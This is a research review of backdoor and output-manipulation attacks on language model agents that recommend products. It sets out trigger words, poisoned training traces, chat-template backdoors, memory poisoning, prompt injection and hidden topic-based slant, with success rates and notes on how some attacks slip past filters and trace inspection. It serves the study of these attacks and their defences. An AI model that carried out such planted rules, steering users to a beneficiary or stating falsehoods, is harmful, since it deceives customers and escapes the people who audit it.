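# Backdoor and output-manipulation attacks that steer the recommendations of language model agents

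## What does it mean to backdoor an agent that recommends?

A language model agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools or opening web pages and acting on what they return. Developers have built such agents for shopping, finance and health care. A user who asks one to buy something usually sees the result but little of how the agent reached it. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule, learned in training or built into the model's packaging, that changes the model's behaviour only when a particular word, topic or situation is present. In an agent that recommends products, the rule can be to choose a particular seller whenever a customer asks for a certain kind of product.

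Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, built a backdoored shopping agent. When a user asks for sneakers, it searches an online catalogue, looks at some listings and picks a pair. The most heavily poisoned versions look only among Adidas products, a brand the researchers chose for the demonstration. On other requests, the agent behaves almost normally. Given 200 shopping requests without the word "sneakers", the backdoored versions bought Adidas goods in 1% of cases or fewer, and an untampered agent never did. Those few Adidas purchases all came on requests for shoes, probably because the model represents "shoes" and "sneakers" in similar ways.

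### One request, step by step

Yang and colleagues describe the agent's loop in terms of ReAct, a common design in which the model writes down its reasoning before each action. The user's request is the query, *q*. At step *i* the model writes a thought and takes an action that follows from it, and the pair of them is *ta*ᵢ. The shop's search engine or a web page then returns something, the *observation* *o*ᵢ. Each new thought and action depends on the query and on everything that has piled up since:

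$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here π is the model's probability distribution over possible next thoughts and actions, θ is its weights (the numbers learned in training), and *O* is the environment's response. The text the agent writes to itself between actions is its *reasoning trace*. In the sneaker example, the agent receives the request, writes a thought about what to search for, searches, gets a list of results, clicks on some and writes further thoughts, and then makes a purchase.

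An attacker can interfere with this chain at several points. The word "sneakers" in the query can alter the agent's first thought, so that it adds "Adidas" to its search and never sees other brands. The agent can also search normally but then buy an Adidas pair because one appears in the results, without weighing the alternatives. In a separate test with translation tools, the researchers left the final answer correct and changed only how the agent reached it. The agent sent the work to one particular translation service, which gave that service the traffic and a chance to read the user's text.

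Early interference matters because later steps build on it. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the agent's loop into planning, memory and tool use, with the output of each stage going back into the context for the next step. In their attacks on a GPT-based agent, the trigger persisted in about 78% of attacks on memory, 60% on tools and 44% on planning. In one of their test tasks, the agent buys the wrong item on a website while appearing to complete the job.

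### A trigger that customers say themselves

The *trigger* is the word, topic or situation that activates a backdoor, which here is "sneakers". The *payload* is what the model does once the trigger appears, which here is to search only for Adidas and make the purchase. The *beneficiary* is whoever the manipulation favours, which would be Adidas if somebody had done this for money.

Yang and colleagues put the rule into the model by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, task-specific dataset. Their dataset was a collection of worked agent tasks, into which they mixed shopping sessions where the agent favoured the brand. Adding or altering training examples so that the model learns the attacker's rule is *data poisoning*, and the *poisoning rate* is the share of the training data that is poisoned. The rate depends on which data is counted, since fifty poisoned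 sessions made up 2.6% of the whole training set but 12.5% of its shopping part. The usual measure of the result is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test cases in which the payload occurs. It needs to be compared with the rate for an untampered agent, which already chose Adidas sneakers 9% of the time in the test where they appeared among ordinary search results.

*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as two conditions on the poisoned model *F*′. For an ordinary input *x* with expected output *y*, *F*′(*x*) ≈ *y*. For an input *x̃* that contains the trigger, *F*′(*x̃*) → *y*\*, the output the attacker wants. Any backdoor has to meet both conditions. The commercial version differs from other backdoors in the choice of *x̃*.

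In a classic backdoor, the attacker picks a secret string that nobody else would type and enters it to trigger the attack. *BadAgent* (2024) includes an attack of this type, in which someone with access to another party's agent types a concealed trigger and the agent then carries out a harmful operation, such as deleting files or buying a chosen item. Yang and colleagues note that the main victim of a classic backdoor is the company that deployed the model. An attacker who wants to sell sneakers instead needs a trigger that customers type of their own accord, because the attacker is not there when they shop. Customers then activate the backdoor without knowing it. Li and colleagues, for example, use the phrase "fast food" as a trigger.

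Using an ordinary phrase as the trigger has a drawback for the attacker, because common words also appear in clean training examples, where they lead to other brands. When Yang and colleagues widened the trigger from sneakers to shirts, boots and clothing in general, the attack became less reliable, which they attribute to this competition from clean data.

### Four points of entry

An attacker can steer an agent's recommendations through the model's weights, the files packaged with the model, the agent's memory or document store, or the pages the agent reads. Different people can tamper with each of these, and they stand to gain different things.

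| Point of entry | Who can reach it | What they change | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A supplier of training data; whoever trains or republishes the model | Training examples, or the weights directly | A preference that travels with every copy, which they can sell to a beneficiary |
| Packaged files | A distributor who repackages the model | The small program that formats each request | Much the same reach, without the cost of training |
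| Memory or document store | An insider at the firm that runs the agent; a seller, through a link the user clicks | Stored notes and reference documents | A preference that outlasts one conversation, for one user or one firm |
| Pages the agent reads | Any seller with a listing | Text on the seller's own page | Sales from whichever agents open that page |

An attacker can also backdoor a model without poisoning its training data, by editing a small part of the weights after training, as Tanveer (2026) does in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. The attacker could publish the altered model on a public registry, and a company might run it without screening the weights. Sellers can sometimes supply training data themselves. The attack in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) adds trigger words to the titles of several items and invents fake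 users who interact with them. A recommender trained on those records pushes any item with the trigger in its title to most users, whatever their tastes. However, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. The real cases listed in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning are a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, Gmail's spam filter and a malware classification service, all of which kept learning from what outsiders sent them.

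A less obvious way to plant a backdoor is through the file a model is packaged in. A model that anyone can download often comes as a single file containing the weights and a *chat template*, a short program that runs on every request and turns the conversation into the exact format the model expects. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, add a few lines to a legitimate model's template and leave the weights alone. When the trigger phrase appears in the user's message, the template inserts a hidden instruction above the operator's own. Filters that inspect the user's input miss it. The attacker only needs to publish a file, and people often download such files from strangers. In April 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held over 1.8 million files in the format the researchers studied, many of them made by volunteers. The payloads tested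 were wrong answers, planted web links and hijacked tool calls. The study did not test brand promotion, although planting a link to a seller's site would be similar.

An insider at the company that runs the agent has an easier time. Fogel and colleagues class this as control over deployment. A person who can rewrite the operator's standing instructions to the model needs no access to training. The same person may well be able to edit the documents the agent consults, and could be acting to earn a supplier's commission or to promote the employer's own products.

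A seller with no inside access has two options. The first is *memory poisoning*, which plants text in an assistant's stored memory to affect later conversations. According to Microsoft (2026), the assistant then treats the planted text as the user's preference, and companies have already tried this with links on their websites. The second is *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in content that the model reads, so that the model treats them as commands. A seller can put these instructions on a product page at no cost, but they work only if an agent opens that page, and they pass through the one channel that input filters check.

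Definitions of "backdoor" vary. Feng and colleagues also apply the term to attacks on memory and tools, while a narrower definition limits it to the weights and the packaged files. The distinction matters in practice because poisoned memory or a hostile page can still compromise an agent whose model is clean, and inspecting the model would not detect those attacks.

### Advertising, brand bias and marketing copy

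A paid promotion that depends on the topic of conversation is not in itself an attack. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and by August had launched them in Britain, Brazil, Japan and other markets. It chooses ads partly by what the user is discussing, which acts as a kind of trigger, so a user asking about recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. But in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises to label each ad as sponsored, keep it separate from the answer and not let it influence the answer. Users can check the first two promises on the screen but have to trust OpenAI on the third. A backdoor breaks all three by putting an unlabelled promotion in the answer itself.

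Models also have preferences that no attacker planted. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models to recommend one of ten skincare products with identical price, rating, reviews and description. Nine brands were fictional and one was real, and the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. But they chose it in fewer than 5% of trials when the fictional product had clearly better specifications, and a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star was enough for the unknown brand to be recommended as often as the real one. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) describes a related preference in agents that search the web, which favour some sources by name among items that satisfy a request equally well.

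Offering a better rival and seeing whether the agent's preference gives way is not a reliable way to tell a backdoor from such a bias. The test would catch the sneaker agent, since its rule is to take the Adidas pair whatever else is on offer. But an unattacked model can also keep its preference when a better rival is available. Chu and Hou found that at the smallest rating advantage they tried, the unknown brand won 92% of the time with the GPT model and only 22% with Claude. An attacker content to win ties would also leave a pattern of choices much like the one in unattacked models. A backdoor differs from a bias because somebody put the preference there for a beneficiary, and the choices alone may not reveal that.

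Marketing written for AI systems is closest to the line between persuasion and manipulation. Marketers use *generative engine optimization* to word product descriptions so that models recommend the product more often. Chu and Hou added claims of clinical evidence to an unknown brand's description while keeping every specification equal to a famous brand's. The unknown brand beat the famous one in 73% of trials, compared with about 4% without the claims. They class this as commercial persuasion, which is right about the mechanism, because the model weighs a description of the product, whereas a prompt injection instructs the model. But the clinical evidence in the experiment was invented, which makes the copy false advertising, and it works without a trigger or a change to the model. A company manipulates the agent itself when its text tells an assistant to remember the company as a trusted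 source. Microsoft likens that practice to adware, since the instruction stays on the user's side and keeps promoting the brand without clear consent.

### Promoting a choice, asserting a falsehood

Attackers who plant a rule in a recommending agent can change what it recommends or what it states as fact. Li and colleagues test both. In their Bias Recommendation attack, a question containing "fast food" makes the model bring up McDonald's regardless of what the user wanted. In Hallucination Injection, a trigger term makes the model confidently state something untrue, for example about a company, a product or a financial matter. Fogel and colleagues found that, across eighteen models, their altered templates cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present and caused no measurable loss when it was absent.

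The two aims leave different evidence. A false statement about a product can be checked against the record, and one clear case is enough to raise suspicion. A recommendation often has no correct answer to check it against. McDonald's is a reasonable reply to a question about fast food, and so is Adidas to someone who wants sneakers, so the bias shows only across replies to many customers, which no single customer sees. An attack can also combine the aims, as when an agent invents a defect in a rival's shoe and then recommends the beneficiary's.

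## How is a backdoor planted in an agent's reasoning and actions?

Developers often build an agent by fine-tuning a general model on *traces*, which are full records of earlier tasks. A shopping trace contains the customer's request, the agent's thoughts and actions, and the shop's replies. The model learns to continue a trace the way the recorded agent did. Yang and colleagues planted their sneaker rule through such traces.

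Two 2024 papers, one by Yang and colleagues and the other *BadAgent*, each claim to be the first study of backdoors in agents. Yang and colleagues knew of three concurrent projects but argued that these covered only triggers in the user's request. They showed that an attacker can also put the trigger in what tools and web pages return, or confine the payload to steps the user never sees.

### How poisoned traces change the training

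An agent's *policy* is the distribution π from the previous section, and fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to make the recorded steps more probable. For poisoned traces, Yang and colleagues write the attacker's aim as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q^*,\,ta^*)\sim D^*}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(ta_i^*\mid q^*,\ ta_{<i}^*,\ o_{<i}^*)\right]$$

*D*\* is the set of poisoned traces, and the star marks anything taken from one: the request *q*\*, the thought and action *ta*ᵢ\* at step *i*, and the shop's earlier replies *o*\*. *N* is the number of steps. Each factor is the probability that the model takes the attacker's step at that point in the session, and their product is the probability that it follows the attacker's whole session. Training raises this probability, on average, across the poisoned traces.

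An attacker can rewrite only the final answer of a chatbot, but can start rewriting an agent's output at any step, each of which has its own factor in the product above. For example, an agent that manages files could receive a request to delete one file, look through the directory as usual, and only then delete everything in it. The shop's replies appear in the formula only as conditions because the attacker cannot edit them. They change only when the backdoor makes the agent search for something different.

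The attacker mixes the poisoned traces with clean ones and runs ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture. The clean traces keep the agent useful for other requests and teach it not to apply the backdoor rule when the trigger is absent.

Yang and colleagues ran their shopping experiments on AgentInstruct, a public collection of 1,866 traces from six kinds of agent task. Of these, 351 come from WebShop, a simulated online shop for testing agents. They used LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a chat model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. GPT-4 wrote the poisoned traces, and the researchers kept those that followed the rule and scored well as shopping sessions. They made 50 for each of two attacks and trained separate models on 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or all 50.

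They also trained a control model on 50 clean traces for the same sneaker requests, to show how much of any change comes from extra training on sneaker requests. Each model then handled 100 new sneaker requests. The attack success rate is the share of sessions in which the agent's thoughts and actions followed the planted rule. The reward is WebShop's score for how well the purchase fits the request.

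| Poisoned traces (share of shopping traces) | Query-Attack: success | Query-Attack: reward | Observation-Attack: success | Observation-Attack: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0% | 61.78 | 7% | 54.76 |
| 5 (1.4%) | 37% | 49.72 | 17% | 45.20 |
| 10 (2.8%) | 51% | 64.15 | 48% | 49.76 |
| 20 (5.4%) | 73% | 56.85 | 49% | 48.40 |
| 30 (7.9%) | 83% | 46.63 | 50% | 44.88 |
| 40 (10.2%) | 100% | 56.46 | 78% | 38.55 |
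| 50 (12.5%) | 100% | 48.33 | 78% | 39.98 |

### Query-Attack: a trigger in the request

In the *Query-Attack*, the customer's words contain the trigger, and the rewriting starts at the first step. The recorded agent adds Adidas to its first search, then spends the rest of the session comparing the returned listings as usual.

Five poisoned traces, 0.3% of the training set, made the agent do this in 37 of 100 test sessions. Forty traces made it do so every time, and the control model never did.

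The attack may also do some harm to performance on other tasks, because a model that learns an unusual first thought for one kind of request may start other requests differently too. Yang and colleagues report adverse effects on the other five tasks at the higher poisoning rates. With 50 poisoned traces, the model scored 23.67 on database tasks, against 28.00 for the control, and 12.17 on knowledge-graph questions, against 14.21. These drops are hard to tell from noise, because adding 50 harmless shopping traces had already lowered the knowledge-graph score from 17.96 to 14.21.

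### Observation-Attack: a trigger in the search results

In the *Observation-Attack*, the trigger is an Adidas pair in the shop's reply, not anything in the customer's request. The agent's first search is normal, and the rewriting starts only after the pair appears.

The researchers chose test requests for which an ordinary search brings up Adidas sneakers, because the rule has no effect otherwise. The 78% success rate therefore applies to sessions in which the trigger appeared, and would be lower over all sneaker requests. Untampered models bought Adidas in 7% to 9% of these sessions, so the attack added about 70 percentage points.

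The agent learned this rule more slowly than the one in the Query-Attack. Success stayed at about 50% between 10 and 30 poisoned traces and levelled off at 78%. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is harder for a model to detect a trigger in an observation than in the request, but they do not isolate the cause. One likely reason is that the request opens the session and affects every later decision, whereas the brand name is one detail in a product list that arrives partway through. Another is competition from clean data, which also weakened the wider triggers. Some ordinary shopping traces probably show the agent buying something else when Adidas goods appear in the results.

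Observation-Attack succeeds less often than Query-Attack, but it harms the agent's other work less because the first thought stays normal. With 50 poisoned traces, the Observation-Attack model scored 17.55 on knowledge-graph questions and 26.00 on database tasks, better than the Query-Attack model on both. Its reward on shopping requests without sneakers was 65.06, above the clean model's 58.64.

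### What the customer loses

Customers who asked for sneakers got worse purchases. With 50 poisoned traces, the average reward fell from the control's 61.78 to 48.33 in the Query-Attack and from 54.76 to 39.98 in the Observation-Attack.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. When no Adidas pair has the right colour or size, the agent may keep browsing until it runs out of turns. When it does buy, the best Adidas pair is often a poorer match than the best pair in the whole shop. Their figures suggest that the poorer match is the main cause. The Query-Attack model with 50 poisoned traces completed 94% of the sneaker requests, compared with 84% for the control, so unfinished sessions cannot explain much of the fall.

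The rewards are also noisy. With ten poisoned traces, the Query-Attack model scored 64.15, higher than the control, although it followed the planted rule in half of its sessions. Each figure averages only 100 requests, so a single row of the table is weak evidence of harm to customers. The overall pattern is more reliable, since eleven of the twelve poisoned models scored below their control.

### Wider triggers and mixed training data

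When the researchers widened the trigger to clothing in general, success with 50 poisoned traces fell to 68% for the Query-Attack and 61% for the Observation-Attack. The clean models never showed the planted behaviour on these requests.

In another test, Yang and colleagues added about 3,800 ordinary chat conversations to the training data, as a developer might do to keep an agent good at general conversation. The 50 poisoned traces then made up 0.9% of the training data but still 12.5% of the shopping traces. The Query-Attack succeeded in 99% of sessions and the Observation-Attack in 64%. The Observation-Attack's success rate had fallen by 14 points, so their conclusion that extra data barely affects the attacks is true only of the Query-Attack.

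The two poisoned models scored within half a point of the clean model on a test of general knowledge. But on shopping requests without sneakers, they earned a reward of about 44, while the clean model earned 53.37. This comparison has no control with extra clean sneaker traces, so the poison may not account for the whole gap. A careful developer might still notice a nine-point drop on ordinary shopping requests.

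### Thought-Attack: a chosen tool and a correct answer

The *Thought-Attack* is the translation test from the previous section, in which the agent picks the attacker's preferred tool and still gives the correct answer.

For this test, Yang and colleagues used ToolBench, a collection of about 126,000 traces in which agents call online services. They trained LLaMA2-7B on about 4,000 of these traces from five categories, including translation. Three services could handle the translation tasks, and the researchers chose one for the attack to favor. They included 80 translation traces in the training data for every version of the model and varied only the share of those traces that used the chosen service, from none to all. They then gave each model 100 translation tasks.

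Success was measured by the number of tasks in which the agent used only the chosen service, and by the number in which it called that service at least once, which is enough for eavesdropping. Training on more traces that used the chosen service made the agents more likely to call it. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as the clean one.

The poisoned data for the Thought-Attack consisted of existing, ordinary traces in which an agent had used the chosen service properly. The researchers left out traces that used its competitors. Each trace would pass an inspection by itself, and only the proportions are suspicious. For the sneaker attacks, by contrast, GPT-4 had to write sessions that favoured Adidas.

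The clean model in this experiment makes the attack look stronger than a neutral baseline would, because none of its training traces used the chosen service. A neutral developer would probably include all three services, and an agent that had seen them equally often might call the chosen one about a third of the time. Part of the measured rise may therefore come from the model learning that the service exists. A strong preference can also arise by accident, since a developer whose records happen to come from one supplier would end up with the same model. The model's behaviour would not show whether the preference was deliberate.

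The experiment covers only translation, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each attack on a single target. The design would fit any task that several suppliers can do, such as booking a flight or arranging a delivery. Yang and colleagues consider this attack harder to detect than the two sneaker attacks, because the final answer shows no sign of it. An existing detection method had already missed most of the poisoned sessions in the sneaker attacks.

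### Triggers that the attacker places in the shop

The trigger in the Observation-Attack is a brand name that any shop might display, but an attacker can also put it in a shop deliberately. *BadAgent* distinguishes *active* triggers, which the attacker types into the agent, from *passive* triggers, which the agent comes across in its surroundings. An attacker can use a passive trigger without access to the agent by leaving it where the agent might find it.

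The shopping experiment in that paper uses a passive trigger. The attacker lists a particular product in the shop, and the backdoored agent buys it as soon as it opens a page showing that product. In a web-browsing experiment, the trigger is an invisible button on a page, which the agent clicks. Unlike prompt injection, both attacks need a model that already contains the backdoor. An experiment with an agent that runs an operating system uses an active trigger, an extra phrase in the command that makes the agent download and run a malicious program.

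*BadAgent* plants backdoors in three models: ChatGLM3-6B and the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of AgentLM, which was adapted from Llama 2 for agent work. It uses two kinds of fine-tuning that train a small set of extra weights. The attack succeeded at least 85% of the time for every combination of model, task and method, and 94% to 100% of the time in the shopping task. No agent carried out the payload without the trigger. On ordinary shopping requests, the backdoored agents took the correct steps 86% to 99% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for untampered agents.

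The researchers held back a tenth of each task's data for testing, which left small test sets. AgentInstruct, which they also used, has 351 shopping traces, so each shopping figure is based on about 35 sessions, and one session changes it by nearly three percentage points.

Matsuoka (2026) raises a more serious reservation in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The main experiments used no more than 500 poisoned examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data for the task. He accepts that the number of examples is low but warns against describing the result as a tiny contamination of a model's full training data. The original paper is inconsistent about the share, giving 50% in its description of the method but labeling the same runs 100% in a table comparing doses.

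That table includes lower doses for ChatGLM3-6B. When a fifth of the training data was poisoned, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time on all three tasks with one fine-tuning method. With the other, it succeeded 86% of the time on shopping tasks and only 35% on operating-system tasks. The shopping attack therefore does not depend on the extreme dose, although the evidence at this lower dose comes from a single model.

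How much the poisoned share matters depends on who the attacker is. *BadAgent* assumes that the attacker trains the model, publishes the weights and waits for others to download them. This attacker can poison as much of the training set as they like, as long as the model still works. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time after further fine-tuning on clean data. Someone who supplies only some of the traces for another company's training set has to succeed with a small share. The sneaker experiments, with 5 to 50 poisoned traces among nearly 2,000, are more useful evidence about that attacker.

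### Control over several steps

In the attacks described so far, a single trigger sets off the payload. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trigger gives weaker control as tasks grow longer, so they build a backdoor that needs a series of triggers in a fixed order. In their scenario, the attacker is a company that offers a ready-made agent for shopping or booking flights, and so controls all of its training.

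A session with this backdoor goes as follows:

1. The request contains the first trigger, and the agent takes the first planted action.
2. The shop replies with a page that contains the second trigger. The attacker explored the shop in advance and knows which page this action leads to.
3. The agent finds the second trigger, having already seen the first, and takes the second planted action. That leads to a page with the third trigger, and so on.

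If the next trigger is missing or a trigger appears out of order, the agent takes a *rollback* action, which ends the planted sequence and returns the agent to normal behaviour. The training data therefore includes incomplete and out-of-order chains as well as complete ones. Complete chains made up about 15% to 23% of the researchers' examples for each step, a high proportion that suits an attacker who controls the whole training set.

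In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues tested four language models on a three-step chain whose payload was to buy the most expensive item in WebShop. AgentLM-7B and AgentEvol-7B, which had earlier training on WebShop, took the planted action every time at every step. Two newer general models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, took it at least 95% of the time at each step. The published average of 97% for Llama3.1 is for single steps. If the steps succeed independently, the model would complete all three in about 92% of sessions. When only part of the chain was present, the four models took a planted action in at most 1% of cases on average.

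Of the variants Qiu and colleagues tested, the closest to a commercial attack uses the word "exactly", which a customer might well use, as its first trigger and makes the agent prefer one brand. AgentLM-7B followed the chain every time and never took a planted action when the chain was incomplete. A rare made-up token, paired with a payload that favoured goods in a set price range, caused false triggers at the last step in about 3% of cases. By these figures, the ordinary word gave the sharper boundary, although Qiu and colleagues write that the rare token did.

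The first version of the attack requires someone to put a meaningless token into the customer's request. The version with "exactly" doesn't, because customers supply the word themselves. It still depends on the shop, because the later triggers come from pages the attacker explored beforehand. If the shop changed its catalogue, the chain would probably break, and the agent would then roll back and shop normally. The attacker would lose the sale, but the customer would see nothing odd.

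Backdoor training made some agents better at their ordinary work. AgentLM-7B completed 38% of normal shopping tasks before fine-tuning, 56% after fine-tuning on clean traces, and 68% with the backdoor. When the researchers replaced the shop's first reply with an empty one, AgentEvol-7B went from 0% to 55% with clean training and 78% with the backdoor. A developer who compared these agents by their test scores would therefore pick the backdoored one. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the broken chains in the training data, which teach the agent to back out when a page is not what it expected.

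The general models did not benefit in the same way. With the backdoor, Llama3.1-8B completed 3% of ordinary shopping tasks and Qwen3-8B 10%, both worse than after clean training alone. Yet both followed the planted sequence almost perfectly. That sequence is easier than ordinary shopping because buying the most expensive item requires no judgement about what the customer wants. Their near-perfect success rates therefore come from agents that nobody would deploy.

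The researchers repeated the attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images of the shop's pages. The planted actions succeeded almost every time at the first two steps. For the third step, the paper gives two success rates, 100% in one table and 75% in another.

### Backdoors in the reasoning trace

The poisoned traces contain the attacker's version of both the agent's reasoning and its actions. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys backdoors that exploit a model's reasoning and sorts them by what happens to that reasoning.

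In *associative* attacks, the model goes straight from the trigger to the planted output without reasoning. One such attack, Breaking of Thought, trains a model to answer without thinking when the trigger is present, which leaves no reasoning to inspect. In *passive* attacks, the model still reasons step by step but follows a planted rule. In *active* attacks, poisoned examples in the prompt lead the model to pick up a flawed pattern and apply it to new problems, so the attacker doesn't need to change the weights.

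The survey by Hu and colleagues classifies the attacks by Yang and colleagues as passive, meaning that the model follows a rule someone else put there. *BadAgent* instead uses "passive" to describe the location of the trigger. By the survey's definition, the sneaker attack is passive even though the customer types the trigger.

How much a reader could learn from the reasoning trace depends on the type of attack in the survey's classification. An associative attack leaves out the reasoning, and its absence is a clue. In a passive attack the reasoning is present, and the attacker decides how much it reveals. The Query-Attack teaches the agent to plan for Adidas in its first thought, so anyone who read the trace would see a brand that the customer never mentioned. In a sample trace from *BadAgent*, the agent even writes that it has detected the trigger. The Thought-Attack leaves much less to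 notice, because the agent writes that it will use a translation service to translate a text, as a clean agent would.

None of these experiments tried to make the reasoning persuasive. Yang and colleagues did not need to, because they measured success only by whether the agent followed the rule. An attacker who expected someone to read the traces could write better excuses into them. Hu and colleagues describe attacks outside shopping in which the planted reasoning looks coherent but leads to the wrong result, and they list plausible-looking poisoned reasoning as a direction for future attacks. The Thought-Attack illustrates their warning that monitoring an agent's output is not enough to guarantee its safety.

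The survey also describes limits on these attacks. Many assume full access to the model, which outsiders lack when a company keeps its weights private. Backdoors rarely carry over between model families, because the models differ in design and training. Attacks on agents usually need good, varied training data to keep working. The sneaker experiments show that 50 poisoned traces can be enough, but someone had to generate and check them.

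### From small models to the agents of 2026

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Yang and colleagues used versions of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, and *BadAgent* tested models with up to 13 billion. *BadAgent* cites the cost of training as the reason and acknowledges that larger models might behave differently. Qiu and colleagues used newer models, from 2024 and 2025, but these still had only about eight billion weights.

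Two newer models of that size, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, took the planted action at each step of the chain about as reliably as the older ones. Skill at the task did not protect an agent either, at least within the range tested. AgentEvol-7B completed 80% of its ordinary shopping tasks, more than any other agent in the study, and followed the planted chain every time.

Matsuoka describes a 2026 attack called Back-Reveal, which planted backdoors in gpt-oss-20b and in smaller models from the Qwen and Mistral families. gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, has about 20 billion weights and is the largest model among the later attacks. Combinations of ordinary words triggered the payload more than 94% of the time. The payload sent out information that the agent had stored about its user, so the result is evidence that newer models can learn hidden rules about tool use, but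 only indirect evidence about recommendations. The attack also used far more data than the sneaker experiments. The researchers generated 2,500 samples for each of 50 trigger patterns in each subject area, or 125,000 per area, and mixed in matching clean samples.

None of this work tests the strongest agents of 2026. Most companies that make them keep the weights private, so an outsider cannot fine-tune them the way these researchers fine-tuned open models. An attacker would need to get poisoned examples into the company's training data, or into the data of a customer who fine-tunes through the company's service, and the researchers did not test either route. WebShop is also simpler than real shopping. It offers a search box and some buttons, while an agent on the open web moves between sites and may ask the customer questions.

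A larger model could be more or less vulnerable. Hu and colleagues report that models with stronger reasoning are more likely to pick up a malicious pattern from examples in the prompt, which suggests that ability alone does not protect them. A rule learned in fine-tuning may behave differently. A stronger agent might also notice more often that the Adidas pair is the wrong size, but it is unclear whether it would then drop the rule or find a reason to buy the shoes anyway.

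The experiments apply most directly to a company that downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on traces from outside suppliers and uses it in its shop. Yang and colleagues used the same set-up with an older model, and they advise checking the quality of outside traces before training on them. Such a check could catch the sneaker traces, where the favoured brand appears in the first thought. It would do little against the Thought-Attack, whose traces are all genuine, unless the company also counted how often each supplier's tool appears.

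## How does a poisoned model come to promote a brand or make false claims?

A chatbot can steer a customer with a single answer, and a recommender can do it by putting one item first. Because neither has to search, click or buy, an attacker who poisons one only has to plant the reply, whereas the sneaker attacks had to plant whole shopping sessions.

### A hidden instruction tied to a topic

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a chatbot to answer as if the user had added an instruction that the user never wrote. The attacker picks a topic and writes a short instruction, the *virtual prompt*. In their main example, the topic is Joe Biden and the instruction is to describe him negatively. Someone who asks about Biden's health care plan then gets the kind of answer the model would give if the question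 ended with that instruction. On other topics the model answers normally. Yan and colleagues define the poisoned model *M* like this:

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the user's request, 𝒳ₜ is the set of all requests on the chosen topic, *p* is the virtual prompt, and ⊕ means appending one text to another. Unlike in prompt injection, the model has learned the instruction and does not read it in its input, so a filter has no text to find.

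To make the poisoned examples, the researchers asked ChatGPT for varied questions about the topic. They gave each question to the model text-davinci-003 with the instruction attached and saved the answer. Then they deleted the instruction, which left ordinary questions with slanted answers, so a model trained on them has to learn the rule from what the answers have in common. The target was Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on about 52,000 instructions and answers. The researchers replaced 520 of those examples, or 1%, with poisoned ones.

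The attacker could be someone who publishes a dataset or works as a data annotator, or it could be the model's developer. A company that wanted its assistant to favour something could put the preference in the assistant's standing instructions, but users sometimes extract those, and an investigator could find them in the logs. A rule learned in training would not appear in the instructions or the logs.

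### Turning answers against a company

Yan and colleagues trained a separate model for each topic and direction of slant, then asked each model 200 new questions about its topic. ChatGPT rated every answer as positive, neutral or negative.

| Topic | Negative answers: clean model | Negative answers: poisoned to be negative | Positive answers: clean model | Positive answers: poisoned to be positive |
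|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 82.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 82% | 97% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 35.5% | 73% |

OpenAI is the only company among the three topics, so it is the closest to a commercial case. A control model, trained on the same questions about OpenAI but with honest answers, gave negative answers 4% of the time. The slanted answers therefore caused the change, not the extra questions on the topic.

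Poisoning the model to disparage OpenAI shifted the sentiment of its answers about the company by 66 percentage points, compared with 15 for praise, because the clean model was already positive in most of its answers. If other companies start from a similar position, a seller would change the model's answers more by paying for criticism of a rival than for praise of itself. Sentiment is only a rough guide to sales, though, because a model that describes one shop warmly won't necessarily choose it over another.

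Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion was the hardest topic to slant because the model's training data already included a great deal about it, while OpenAI was still fairly new. If so, a young company with little written about it would be easier to smear than an old one. Three topics are too few to establish this, but another of their tests supports the idea that honest text weakens the planted opinion. When they mixed in as many honest examples about Biden as poisoned ones, negative answers fell from 44.5% to 21.5%.

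The slant can be mild. One test question was about the data OpenAI uses to train its models. The clean model listed articles, books and other text. The negatively poisoned model gave a similar list and added that such data may be too narrow to make the models reliable. The positively poisoned model's answer included the claim that the variety of data made the models more accurate. A reader would probably accept either comment. GPT-4 rated the clean answer 7 out of 10, the negative one 8 and the positive one 9.

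On average, though, the slant lowered quality. Scores for answers about OpenAI fell from 7.0 to 4.4 with the negative slant and to 6.0 with the positive one, while scores for answers to general questions stayed at about 5. The teacher model's score fell by about as much, from 7.1 to 4.7, when the researchers gave it the negative instruction openly. The loss therefore comes from following the instruction, whether the model reads it or has learned it. When Yan and colleagues read the answers, they found the bias hard to identify without looking things up.

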